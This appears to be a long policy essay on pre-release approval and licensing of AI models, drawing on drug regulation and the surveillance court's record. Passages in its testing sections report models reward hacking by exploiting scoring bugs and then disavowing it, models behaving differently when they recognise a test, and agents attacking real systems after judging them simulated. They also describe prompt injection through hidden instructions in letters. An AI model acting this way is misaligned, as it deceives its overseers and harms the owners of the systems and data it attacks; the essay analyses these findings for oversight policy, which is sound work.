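Even if an approver examines a model early enough, they still need a test that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. People who want an "FDA for AI" have drug trials in mind. Carpenter and Ezell note that the threat of a veto makes drug companies test more.

A trial supports conclusions about future patients because they will take the same molecule. For example, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. (That is the 95% confidence limit, and it assumes that the trial patients resemble the later ones.)

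AI evaluators can run far more trials than drug companies can. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs are a rate of about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 3,000 tests would have an 88% chance of showing no break-ins, while 70,000 would have a 95% chance of showing at least one. These figures assume the runs are independent, which is too optimistic because four of the six break-ins came from the same exercise. A developer can still run 70,000 tests, but making them resemble what the model will do later is harder.

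The comparison with drugs fails partly because it is unclear what the regulated product is. A developer can adjust a model's parameters after a test. A customer can connect the model to software that gives it new tools, or remove the developer's safeguards if the weights are public. Each change can alter the risk, and Carpenter and Ezell say there is no settled rule for when a changed model counts as new. This makes it harder to accumulate evidence for a trial-based standard. Doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients on one drug, but a regulator may learn little about a model in one company's software from an incident report about the same model in another's.

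Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they can measure it, estimate its probability and predict what it will do to a patient. For some AI harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, evaluators can describe the event but have no good way to assign it a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. In other cases, nobody has thought of the event yet. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI evaluators can make the same kind of mistake.

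A trial-based standard compares the observed rate of some harm with an acceptable rate, but a catastrophe has no observed rate. Evaluators therefore measure a substitute, such as a score on hacking exercises. Drug regulators also use substitutes, as when they approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before knowing whether patients live longer. Physicians can later check whether the patients whose tumors shrank did live longer. AI evaluators can't check whether a given hacking score predicts a catastrophe, because they have no past AI catastrophes to compare it with.

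The third difference is that AI risks can spread. If a drug in a small trial proves toxic, it mostly harms the people who took it, whereas OpenAI's tests affected Hugging Face, which had not volunteered for them. Drug companies begin with a few volunteers because a small trial limits the harm, but a small AI test may not. An average rate of harm is also less informative when one event could outweigh all the others. Carpenter and Ezell add that spreading risks make international coordination far more important for AI than for drugs, since an approver in one country may have no say over a model developed in another.

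Approvers may also see only part of the evidence. Drug companies have to register their trials, and hospitals and outside scientists usually know about them. An AI company can run tests in private and submit only the results that look good. Approvers can't rely on promises of further tests after approval to make up for missing evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

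Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with lighter rules could eventually make approval of AI models workable. But they wrote before the break-ins of 2026, and even then they identified the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a molecule, an AI model might act differently when it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warned that training might teach models to behave better in tests than in real use, and Bengio and colleagues have since reported that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart.

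Models also exploit the tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring software. When evaluators asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and acknowledged that users did not want them. Interviewing such a model would therefore have given an approver the wrong idea of what it would do.

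Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, an organization that warns of extinction from AI, gives results for one task under several prompts. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem.

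The Anthropic incidents show that a lot can depend on whether a model treats its surroundings as real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that it had reached a real company's systems but continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and noted that its plan would be unacceptable if so, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The exercises differed, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

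Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and tested two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning. In every case of harmful action, the model had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

If the models really would hold back in the outside world, this result makes them look more dangerous than they are. But Mythos 5 was wrong about its surroundings, and a later model could be wrong too. Conversely, a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test. Making the test more realistic helps, but real internet access caused the trouble here.

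### What test scores do show

Critics of testing can overstate its limits. Some tests clearly separate one model from another, and a failed test can be very good evidence. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network is able to do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. An approver can refuse permission on that basis, but a passed test is hard to interpret.

In early December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of model behavior. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan must have run Astra more than 100 times to get a rate as low as 0.8%, so the gap between Astra and Gemini is far too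 large to be chance.

Gray Swan's independence is less certain. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. An OpenAI model came first in the cheating evaluation. But Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and other customers' models did badly.

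A second test partly confirms the ranking. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also put Grok and Gemini among the worst, with cheating rates of 78% and 75%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 11%, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, so any OpenAI models CheatBench included had rates at least that high. It may not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra. An agency could reasonably use these results to avoid the worst models, but Opus 5.5 would meet a legal limit of, say, 10% on one test and exceed it on the other.

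The ranking also depends on the kind of misbehavior. Gray Swan measured how often attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google had the best results, with attackers succeeding against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia.

None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. A weak model that cheats in 60% of runs by copying an answer key may be less dangerous than a strong one that cheats in 0.8% by breaking into a computer. The number of tasks also matters, since 0.8% of a million tasks is 8,000 cases. To estimate catastrophic risk, an approver would also need to know how often cheating leads to something worse and whether anyone would stop it in time.

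A model's setup can matter as much as the choice of model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during hacking exercises. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software cut the rate by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. By comparison, the model with the highest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker cheated about 79 times as often as the model with the lowest. The comparison is rough because the tests measure different behavior, but it suggests that an approver who knows only a model's name and score lacks important information about how it will behave.

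Scores that measure something closer to the feared harm would help approvers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An approver could set a minimum cost, which is easier to connect to misuse than a general cheating rate. The approver would still not know how many attackers are willing to pay that much or whether they could carry out the rest of the plan.

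### A model that passes a test and then gets a new job

Imagine a company submits a model for federal review before releasing it. The model does poorly on the hacking tests, so officials do not object to its release. Six months later, a benefits agency uses it to answer routine letters.

| Fact | During the review | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The one the company submitted | An update from four months later |
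| Surrounding software | The evaluators' | The agency's, with its own instructions |
| Tools | Isolated practice machines | Email, a case database and the ability to run code |
| Data | Made up | Claimants' medical and bank records |
| Who can send it text | Evaluators | Anyone who writes to the agency |
| Volume | 5,000 runs | 2 million letters a year |
| Monitoring | Experts study the results | A clerk reads one letter in 200 |

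The review still provides some evidence about the model's hacking ability, unless the update or the new tools improved that ability. It doesn't cover the other facts. Officials tested whether the model could attack a computer, but the agency needs to know whether an outsider could use a letter to take control of the model. If 1,000 people each made up to 15 attempts and Gray Swan's rates applied, about 23 would succeed against the most resistant model on its tracker and 943 against the least resistant. A successful letter might make the model email a stranger's bank details to the attacker, and the model would need no hacking skill to do that.

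The new setup might also be safer. The agency could turn on filters that the evaluators had switched off and require a person to approve every outgoing email. Nobody would know which effect was larger without testing the whole system.

The agency may not have to test the model, because answering routine letters is not high-impact AI under OMB's memorandum. The release review covered the model without these tools and data, so the combination could fall outside both rules. Even if the agency later had to test the model because it was using it to flag fraudulent claims, it might never test it with a malicious letter.

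One solution would be a permit for the whole system, naming the model's version, its tools and the data it can reach. If the permit lapsed whenever any of these changed, frequent updates would cause the same problem as under O'Keefe's proposal. A more practical rule would require a new test only when a change gives the model significantly more ability or access, for example when the agency first lets it send email without a clerk's approval.

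## Whether approvers refuse and whether a refusal holds

Critics of permission rules expect approvers to consent even when they see a model in time and correctly conclude that it is dangerous. The critics also expect a refusal to achieve little, because another developer, probably a Chinese one, will soon offer a similar model.

### Why an approver might consent

In a federal agency, the approver and the applicant usually answer to the same person. An agency head who wants a system running by spring can make that clear to the chief AI officer without putting anything in writing. At Homeland Security, the chief AI officer can now waive even the department's own prohibitions. In release reviews, the applicant is a company, but the reviewers still work for a president who wants the United States to lead the world in AI.

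The downsides of a delay are also much easier to see than its benefits. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, Sam Altman announced it with the words "Bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. Customers learned at once what they were not getting, but if the limit prevented an attack, even the officials who asked for it will never know.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and that blocking it would cost $2 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the official should refuse. But an official who refuses will always appear to have wasted $2 billion, while one who consents will look right 99 times out of 100.

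Fear of being blamed for a disaster pushes officials toward caution. But AI approvers may not feel this fear strongly until a model they approved has caused a disaster.

Competition with China makes it even harder for approvers to refuse. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a strong model, Kimi K3. David Sacks responded that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi complains that people use each Chinese success to argue against nearly any precaution, including the filters on American models.

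The June withdrawal of Fable and Mythos gave that argument some support. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the withdrawal gave it a way to market the model but didn't help build it. The paper also notes that China requires a security assessment and a government filing before a company offers a model to the public. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Those reviews cover political content, so they are poor evidence that China checks for dangerous capabilities, but they show that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry.

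### The surveillance court's record

There isn't enough data on AI approvals to tell whether approvers refuse. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, has a much longer record of decisions. American agencies usually need its permission to wiretap or search a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. Its eleven judges hear almost entirely from the government, since the target doesn't know about the request.

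Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, counted 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, of which the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. The court's recent figures look quite different, mainly because the method of counting changed.

| Period | Basis of the count | Applications | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2002 | Final applications | About 15,200 | Fewer than 10 | None recorded |
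| 2017 | Includes proposals the government dropped | 1,372 | 353 | 71 |
| 2024 | Includes proposals the government dropped | 308 | 64 | 15 |
| 2025 | Includes proposals the government dropped | 257 | 82 | 18 |
| 2025 | Final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 | 0 |

The figures up to 2017 come from *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table kept by the privacy group EPIC. The 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and leave out a few other kinds of request. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. The court changed or denied 39% of that year's applications on one count, but changed 3% and denied none on the other.

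The difference comes from how the court works. The government must normally submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer at the court looks for weaknesses, often telephones the government's lawyers and writes an analysis for the judge, who then indicates the likely ruling. The government can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the request. The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), told senators that the usual statistics left out these earlier changes and withdrawals because they covered only final applications. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively after the court asked questions or intervened.

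The zero for the early decades leaves out a few cases in which the court resisted. In 1997 the court declined to approve one application as written, and the government moved to withdraw it. In 2002 the court approved two applications only with changes. The government appealed, and a higher court ordered the judges to grant both as submitted. But even if Walton's 24.4% had applied throughout those years, most requests would have gone through unchanged.

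A modification also isn't a refusal, and can be as minor as a shorter time limit or an extra report to the court. When a judge approves some targets but not others, the courts count that separately as a partial denial. A former chief judge said in March 2026 that the judges often push back and are not a "rubber stamp", according to MLex (2026). The count of partial denials supports that claim, though a judge defending the court is not a neutral source.

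### What would show that an approver is doing its job

Clarke gives a good reason not to read much into a high approval rate. Applications take time, and lawyers who deal with the same judges every week don't want to embarrass themselves. If they can predict the ruling, they won't bring losing requests. Ordinary criminal wiretaps show the same pattern, with judges approving 99.93% of 50,419 requests between 1968 and 2012. (Critics could reply that those judges are too lenient as well, although a defendant can usually challenge an ordinary wiretap at trial.)

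Two hypothetical agencies each approve 98 of 100 applications to use AI. At the first, staff drafted 150 proposals but dropped 50 because they expected a refusal, and outside auditors later find that 2 of the 98 approved systems are unsafe. At the second, staff dropped almost no proposals, and the auditors find 30 unsafe systems. The agencies have the same approval rate, but a reviewer could tell them apart using records of abandoned and amended proposals together with an audit of approved systems.

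Congress could also have testers submit deliberately flawed applications, as security testers try to carry fake weapons through airports. Or it could compare how often different approvers say yes. The surveillance court's judges take turns on weekly duty, so they should get roughly similar requests. If some approve far more than others, the outcome depends on the judge as well as the quality of the application.

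The Justice Department's inspector general audited 29 FBI applications that the surveillance court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, and found that the FBI had failed to follow its fact-checking procedures in all 29 (DOJ OIG, 2021). The department, which had filed the applications, reported 209 errors in them to the court and judged four to be material, so by its count at most four applications contained a material error. Even if that judgment was right, the judges had approved applications whose facts the FBI had not properly checked.

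Applications then fell by 81% between 2017 and 2025. The FBI may have stopped bringing weak ones after the inspector general's criticism, or it may have moved to powers that don't require a judge to approve each target. National security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without a judge, don't seem to explain the fall, because those concerning Americans also fell, from 9,006 to 7,519. Other surveillance powers might explain it.

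The surveillance court's record therefore suggests that an approver who hears only from the applicant can improve a request but will often miss false information in it. The record doesn't show that approvers consent to everything. AI approvers have the same problem, and most of them lack the judges' independence. They also lack the clear standard that Clarke's argument depends on, and a developer that has never seen the rules can't reliably drop its weak applications in advance. If every model passed the White House's secret framework on the first attempt, that would be more suspicious than the same approval rate at the surveillance court.

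### Refusal for political reasons

An approver may also refuse too readily. In one example from the Center for American Progress, one party's committee gets a new model before an election while the other party's waits. In another, a president blocks one company's model but allows a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Center also worries that officials could secretly make a model's release conditional on changes to what it tells users. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but the government published so little that outsiders can't tell.

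The fear that approvers could be captured predates the Trump administration's system. Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a board with the final say over who builds the strongest models could become the most powerful group in the world, giving companies and politicians strong reasons to try to capture it.

Disclosure would help most with the two party committees. If the government had to publish the names of trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them, the excluded committee could complain immediately. Going to court might take too long, since the election could be over before an appeal is decided. A rule giving both committees access on the same day would be simpler.

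For the two companies, courts would be more useful, provided that the government had published a standard and given written reasons. A judge could then ask why the government made different decisions about two models with similar test results. The main criminal conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover the president, so Congress would also need to give the decision to someone the law does cover, or write a new rule.

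Secret demands about content are the hardest to deal with because the company may prefer to comply quietly. Congress could require officials to disclose every condition they attach to an approval and protect employees who report hidden ones. Some evidence about dangerous capabilities would have to stay classified, but judges can examine it in private. The surveillance court sometimes appoints outside experts to assist it, and did so seven times in 2024. An AI court could do the same to avoid hearing only from the government.

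The Center also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. This would be of limited help, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A better safeguard would be for each restriction to expire after, say, 60 days unless a court or Congress extended it, so that a president with a weak case couldn't keep it in place by doing nothing.

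### How long a refusal lasts

In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would gain "a few years" at most. Their essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, points out that a malicious developer can ignore the license, so the government would have to find unlicensed training by watching data centers. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, would cost less than $1 million to train. As costs fall, they argued, there would eventually be too many capable developers to police without extreme surveillance.

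Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single flaw in it affects them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. The few licensed developers would also gain more influence over public opinion and their own regulation.

They were right that capabilities would spread, and even "a few years" now looks too long. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cyber capabilities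 at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber gap of six to seven months.

However, the gap isn't clearly vanishing. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the general lag at three months, slightly less than in May. A lag in months can also understate the difference when the leading models are improving quickly.

An attacker who wants only to break into a small, badly defended company may be better off with Kimi K3 than with the leading American models, even though it is weaker. CAISI and the UK institute tested it on exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for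 the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

The spread of capabilities matched the 2023 prediction less closely, because the models that compete with the American frontier come from a few large companies rather than hundreds of cheap projects. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it far beyond an amateur's budget. Governments could in principle supervise so few developers, but an American license doesn't bind a company in Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the American market even though the United States went without a license until 2026, and licensing might concentrate the market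 further.

### Learning from the models that companies release

Chinese companies' catching up depends partly on American models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through middlemen who hid where the requests came from. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it greatly reduces their costs and development time. They found that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

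If so, Moonshot worked fast, because Fable 5 had been public for less than a month in total when the two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23.

The agencies may be exaggerating. thezvi thinks that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the only cause of its improvement, since the model's size explains much of it and its overall score was in line with earlier Chinese progress. The advisory also gets dates wrong, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

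The disagreement matters for licensing because nobody can distill a model they can't query. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Anthropic limited Mythos to participants in Project Glasswing and offered some of its abilities to the public through Fable. If the agencies are right about how much distillation matters, refusing a public release also keeps rivals from distilling the model and could lengthen their lag. If thezvi is right, rivals would catch up almost as soon without distillation.

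An approver could also allow a release on the condition that the developer guards against distillation. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. These measures won't catch every distiller, but they would give the approver an option between open access and no access.

### Using a twelve-month delay

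Defenders of licensing can accept that a refusal is temporary and still support it. Postponing harm prevents some of it, and a delay prevents more if people use the time to strengthen their defenses.

As an invented example, suppose attackers with a certain model would do 100 units of damage a year against today's defenses, and a year of serious work would halve the damage in every later year. Suppose also that the refusal keeps the model from attackers for exactly 12 months.

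| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Delay, but defenders wait for the attacks | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Delay, and defenders start at once | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The delay saves 50 units if defenders waste it and 100 if they use it. The difference could be much larger for a single catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, because postponing it by a year would be worth far less than preparing well enough to prevent it.

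It would be difficult to make a refusal hold for twelve months. At current lags, an open-weight model with similar abilities would probably appear after about six months. The refusal would also have to cover every American developer with a comparable model, and those developers would have to keep their weights from being stolen. Twelve months is more plausible for the most difficult abilities, such as the full exploits that Kimi K3 failed to produce, or if blocking distillation slows rivals down a lot.

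In the first weeks, the approver would have to tell defenders what the model can do and give them access to it. Project Glasswing did something like this for selected companies and agencies. If the government withholds a model from everyone, defenders lose the best tool for finding their own weaknesses.

Over the next few months, defenders would use the model to find flaws, and software companies would write and test fixes. Hospitals, water utilities and other users would then have to install the fixes, which may be the slowest part because many have old equipment and few technical staff. If defenders found 80% of the important flaws, companies fixed 90% of those and users installed the fixes on 70% of machines, together they would remove about half the exposure (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504). If users installed the fixes on only 30% of machines, that would fall to about a fifth. Money for installation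 could therefore matter more than a longer refusal.

Some dangers take longer to reduce. Howard, who opposes licensing, would rather secure sensitive infrastructure, such as chemical laboratories and benchtop DNA printers that someone might use to make a pathogen. Securing all these printers would be a big job, but much smaller than controlling the world's computers. It probably couldn't be finished in a year, though a delay would give governments time to start with the most dangerous machines. His proposal works well alongside a temporary refusal, even though he presents it as an alternative.

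The approver would also need to check progress and decide in advance what would end the delay. Otherwise officials could keep extending the delay while little gets done. The June withdrawal had the opposite problem. It lasted 18 days, which is far too short for most organizations to repair anything.

Delay also harms defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic's products valuable. A small company that no government would choose as a trusted partner can use such models to protect itself. The case for refusal is therefore strongest for abilities that help attackers much more than defenders.

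### Foreign models and the government's own use of AI

The spread of open-weight models does much less to weaken rules on how the US government itself uses AI. If Congress forbids the FBI to choose suspects with an unapproved system, the ban still applies when a Chinese company publishes an excellent model for the purpose. Similarly, the FBI needs a warrant for a wiretap even if other governments tap phones freely.

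Open-weight models make such a rule easier to break in secret. Officials can download one and run it on their own computers, so they don't need a vendor that might refuse or report them. Contracts like Anthropic's therefore offer less protection, and audits and testimony from government employees become more important.

Foreign competition could also persuade officials to relax the rules. This is most likely for weapons, where people could die if an enemy's system is faster. Competition is a poor argument for letting software choose whom to prosecute, because China gains no advantage when American prosecutors have to ask permission.

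## The case that modest rules build the institutions needed later

Defenders of permission rules can concede most of these criticisms and still want the rules, because a government learns how to regulate by doing it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The institution-building argument has four premises.

1. Strong rules need trained staff, reliable tests, legal powers and enough trust that companies and the public will accept a refusal.
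2. These things take years to form.
3. Modest rules form them.
4. When a crisis comes, lawmakers extend the institutions they already have.

If all four are true, a government that may one day have to block a dangerous model should start with rules it can manage now.

Strong rules need staff and tests, and the response to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 showed what happens without enough of them. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the institute says, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to the model.

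It is less obvious that modest rules would have helped. Charles Lindblom gave the classic defense of small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials can't foresee all the effects of a large reform, so they do better to compare a few options close to current policy, try one and correct their mistakes. For example, a state that makes companies report AI incidents will find out which incidents its definition misses and can write a better one.

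Lindblom explains how people can learn from small steps, but not why they would keep taking them. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) offers a reason. An institution is hard to set up, people get better at working with it, and others make plans that depend on it, so it becomes harder to abandon every year. This happens inside companies too. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulation often makes a firm create a compliance department, which produces data and acts as a translator for the agency. A government that later wants a stricter rule will already have a contact inside the firm.

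Badly designed institutions also become harder to replace, for the same reasons. Kathleen Thelen's *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) distinguishes two ways institutions change. One is layering, in which lawmakers add new rules to old ones, and the other is conversion, in which politicians turn an existing body to new purposes. Defenders of modest AI rules are counting on layering, but conversion could defeat their plan, because a new administration can keep the office and change what it works on.

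### Drug regulation from 1906 to 1962

American drug regulation is probably the best example of the argument working, though it took 56 years and two disasters.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of misbranded drugs, and in 1912 Congress extended the ban to false claims about a drug's benefits, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. Companies did not need permission to sell a drug. Officials could only inspect drugs already on the market and remove the ones that broke the law.

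The FDA learned what this law lacked by enforcing it. FDA's *Part II* lists changes the agency wanted in the early 1930s, including a clear right to inspect factories and control over advertising. A reform bill reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937, the liquid medicine that nobody had tested for toxicity killed 107 people by the FDA's count, or 105 according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

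The 1906 act gave the FDA inspectors to track down the remaining bottles, but hardly any legal grounds for seizing them. Selling a poisonous drug was not in itself illegal, so the agency relied on the label, which called the product an "elixir". That word implied alcohol, and the medicine contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case.

Congress passed the new law in 1938. Because of the earlier act, it already had a working agency, evidence of the powers that agency lacked, and a bill under discussion. The deaths then persuaded enough members to vote for the law. Companies now had to test a drug for safety and send the results to the FDA before selling it. The agency received more than 1,200 applications in the first year, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

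This was a weak permission rule, because a company could start selling if the FDA did not act within a set period, normally 60 days.

In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. As a graduate student in 1937, she had helped identify the poison in the elixir. Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its evidence of safety was inadequate, and each time it had to submit more and the 60 days began again. After reading a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She was still waiting in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

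The 1938 act had given Kelsey an application to review, a paid job reviewing it and the power to keep the drug off the market while her questions went unanswered. It did not give her control over trials. According to *Orphans in the Market*, companies could freely send experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as the drugs carried a label saying they were experimental. Richardson-Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. Kelsey's refusal blocked sales but not use before approval, much as a release review today doesn't cover a developer's internal use of a model.

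Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, mainly intended to lower prices, but it lacked support in the Senate. News reports about Kelsey then built public support for stronger regulation, as *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* recounts. In October 1962, Congress passed a heavily revised bill without most of the price provisions. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also required the FDA to give explicit approval and gave the agency authority over trials.

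Congress could do all this by amending a procedure that the FDA had run for 24 years. Reviewers already received an application for every new drug, so lawmakers only had to change what companies must prove and what happened if the agency did not respond. They also had the example of Kelsey, a reviewer who had resisted a company and been right.

The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Congress used the crisis to pass a reform that was already drafted, whether or not it fit the disaster. This supports the premise that lawmakers extend what they already have. It also suggests that reformers should choose carefully which drafts to have ready before a crisis.

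### What the drug case leaves open

People cite drug regulation because it worked, so it is weak evidence of how often modest rules grow into strong ones. Even Carpenter and Ezell, who are hopeful about lighter rules, find no evidence that regulation moves in any one direction. In their one encouraging example, European drug regulators started out less strict than the FDA and moved toward its standards, though one might have expected the FDA to move toward theirs.

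Vaccines are an exception to the pattern of weak rules coming before strong ones. They were subject to something like approval before sale from 1902, four years before the weaker law on drugs. Congress acted after a contaminated diphtheria treatment killed 13 children in St. Louis, and it could give the job to a federal laboratory that had existed since 1887. So a strong rule does not always need a weak one first, because the expertise it requires can come from a research laboratory as well as from a modest rule.

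Critics also dispute whether the strong rules were any good. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that committed drug companies to unreliable animal tests, and notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice. It does in some rabbits, so better animal tests might have caught it. The criticism is of the choice of test, not the decision to require one, but it applies well to AI. If a regulator adopts today's hacking exercises as its official standard, companies may still be running them long after researchers have found something better.

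### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment

A new regulator may start out with the wrong job. In 1954 Congress told the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public by deciding whether reactors were safe. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as claimed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research to another agency.

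This history gives some support to defenders of modest rules, because the new regulator inherited trained staff, a body of law and records on every licensed reactor. But twenty years of both promoting and regulating nuclear power had left its experts used to granting approval. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the agency regulated.

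The Office of Technology Assessment was better designed, but it did not last. Congress created it in 1972 to give members expert advice on technology, and a board with equal numbers from each party oversaw it. The office produced about 750 studies. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they wanted to show they could cut Congress's own budget. The office closed in September 1995, and its staff found other work.

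Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so an institution can exist in law for decades with no staff. The congressional research office that O'Keefe proposes would depend on the same yearly funding decision. The Government Accountability Office began doing some technology assessments in 2002, so the work resumed after seven years, with different people.

The institution-building argument holds only if an office lasts until the crisis that makes it useful. If an office had a 10% chance of losing its funding each year (an invented figure), it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 21% chance of lasting fifteen.

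### The federal testing center since 2023

The closest thing the United States has to an FDA for AI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. That November it started a task force with other agencies to test AI for national security risks. NIST (2024) presented the task force as carrying out NSM-25, the memorandum that President Trump has since rescinded.

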